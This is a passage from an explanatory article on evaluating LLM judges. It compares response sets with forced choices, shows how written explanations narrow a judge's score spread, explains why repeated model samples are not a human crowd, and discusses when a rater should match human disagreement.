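No calculation can recover the response sets from the forced choices alone, because people and Judge B have different sets but the same 45%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets can be recovered only if the task has a separate option for every combination of answers. In a yes/no task, one could add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

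They compare four ways to summarize the ratings of an item:

- The most common forced choice, which they compare using the share of matching labels.
- The distribution of forced choices, which they compare using a measure such as Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- The set of answers that at least some chosen share of raters consider reasonable.
- The share of raters who consider each answer reasonable, which they compare using mean squared error.

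For people and Judge A, the last summary is 60% for Yes and 70% for No. These add up to more than 100% because some raters chose both. Judge A's mean squared error is zero because its figures match people's. Judge B's figures are 45% and 55%, so its mean squared error is (0.15² + 0.15²) / 2, or 0.0225.

The researchers tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first.

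The size of these losses depends on accepting response sets as the standard. Response sets are a sensible standard when the judge's future users will have different policies for unclear cases. If an organization already has one policy, it could put that policy in the instructions and ask for a single answer. People may also differ in how readily they call two answers reasonable, which would add a new source of variation.

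### Written reasoning narrows a judge's scores

An LLM judge that rates an answer from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely those probabilities were spread when the judge wrote a short explanation before scoring and when it scored immediately. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, after the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The spread was also narrower with an explanation in every other test of GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

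The narrower scores were often less accurate. When the researchers used the average score instead of the most likely one, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, leaving it out raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when the model scored answers one at a time. But explanations usually helped when judges chose directly between two answers. All the judges are now old models, and current models that reason at length may behave differently.

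Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. But they measured the spread after only one explanation per judgement. A judge might write explanations favouring "acceptable" half the time and "unacceptable" the other half, and assign 99% probability to the favoured label each time. The spread after any one explanation would be tiny, although the judge's answers over many runs would be evenly split. Measuring its full uncertainty would require sampling the explanations as well as the final scores.

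Even without explanations, GPT-4o's spread is not a good estimate of human disagreement. Its correlation with people's spread was between 0.24 and 0.27 in comparisons of two answers. For ratings of single answers, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness but about zero for verbosity.

### Why repeated answers are not a crowd

Russo and colleagues match each human judgement with one answer from the model, but the two samples vary for different reasons. Human judgements vary because people have different experiences and values. Repeated answers from a model come from the same system and prompt, and differ only because the software picks words at random according to their probabilities.

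Repeated answers from one AI judge also usually differ much less than answers from different people. In Elangovan and colleagues' test, agreement (alpha) was 0.96 among 20 answers per item from the same judge and 0.70 among answers from five people.

The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, a setting the researcher chooses. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, that becomes about 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2. At 0, the model always gives its most likely answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised GPT-4o-mini's average gap on the Reddit dilemmas from 25 points to 34. No temperature corresponds to a human population, so a good match at one setting may not hold for another model or task.

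Adding variety to the prompt is more promising, but the kind of variety matters. When Russo and colleagues gave models the age and gender of imaginary Reddit users, the gap was 29 points, no smaller than for many models without personas. A panel of models reduced the gap only slightly, perhaps because the models tend to make the same judgements. Drawing different values for each answer worked much better.

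Repeated sampling is a fair test of a system meant to simulate many respondents, because its users will sample it the same way. To test whether a model can predict how divided people are, one could instead ask it to estimate the share of people who would call the behaviour acceptable, then compare that estimate with the share who did. A model could do well on this second test even if it gave the same verdict every time it was asked to judge the behaviour.

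### When a rater should match human disagreement

Whether a rater should reproduce the spread of human answers depends on why people disagree. If five people count the objects in a picture and one miscounts, a rater that is wrong a fifth of the time would match their distribution, but a rater that is always right would be better. Elangovan and colleagues similarly distinguish mistakes from differences in perception, such as how readable a text seems. The two are often mixed, but asking the same people again later can help separate them, since people are less likely to repeat a careless error than a considered opinion.

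A simulated opinion survey is meant to show how opinions are distributed, so a model that always gives the majority view would be useless for that purpose. A content moderation system, however, has to make one decision about each comment, so it needs a rule for contested cases. If it drew its verdicts at random in proportion to public opinion, it would treat identical comments differently.

The same problem arises with moral advice. A chatbot that matched an even split of opinion would tell half of the users with the same story that they had behaved acceptably and the other half that they had not. Russo and colleagues point out that people often receive only one reply, and suggest that a model could present several moral perspectives in it. Such a reply would inform each user better than a random verdict, but a test that records only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" could not give it credit.
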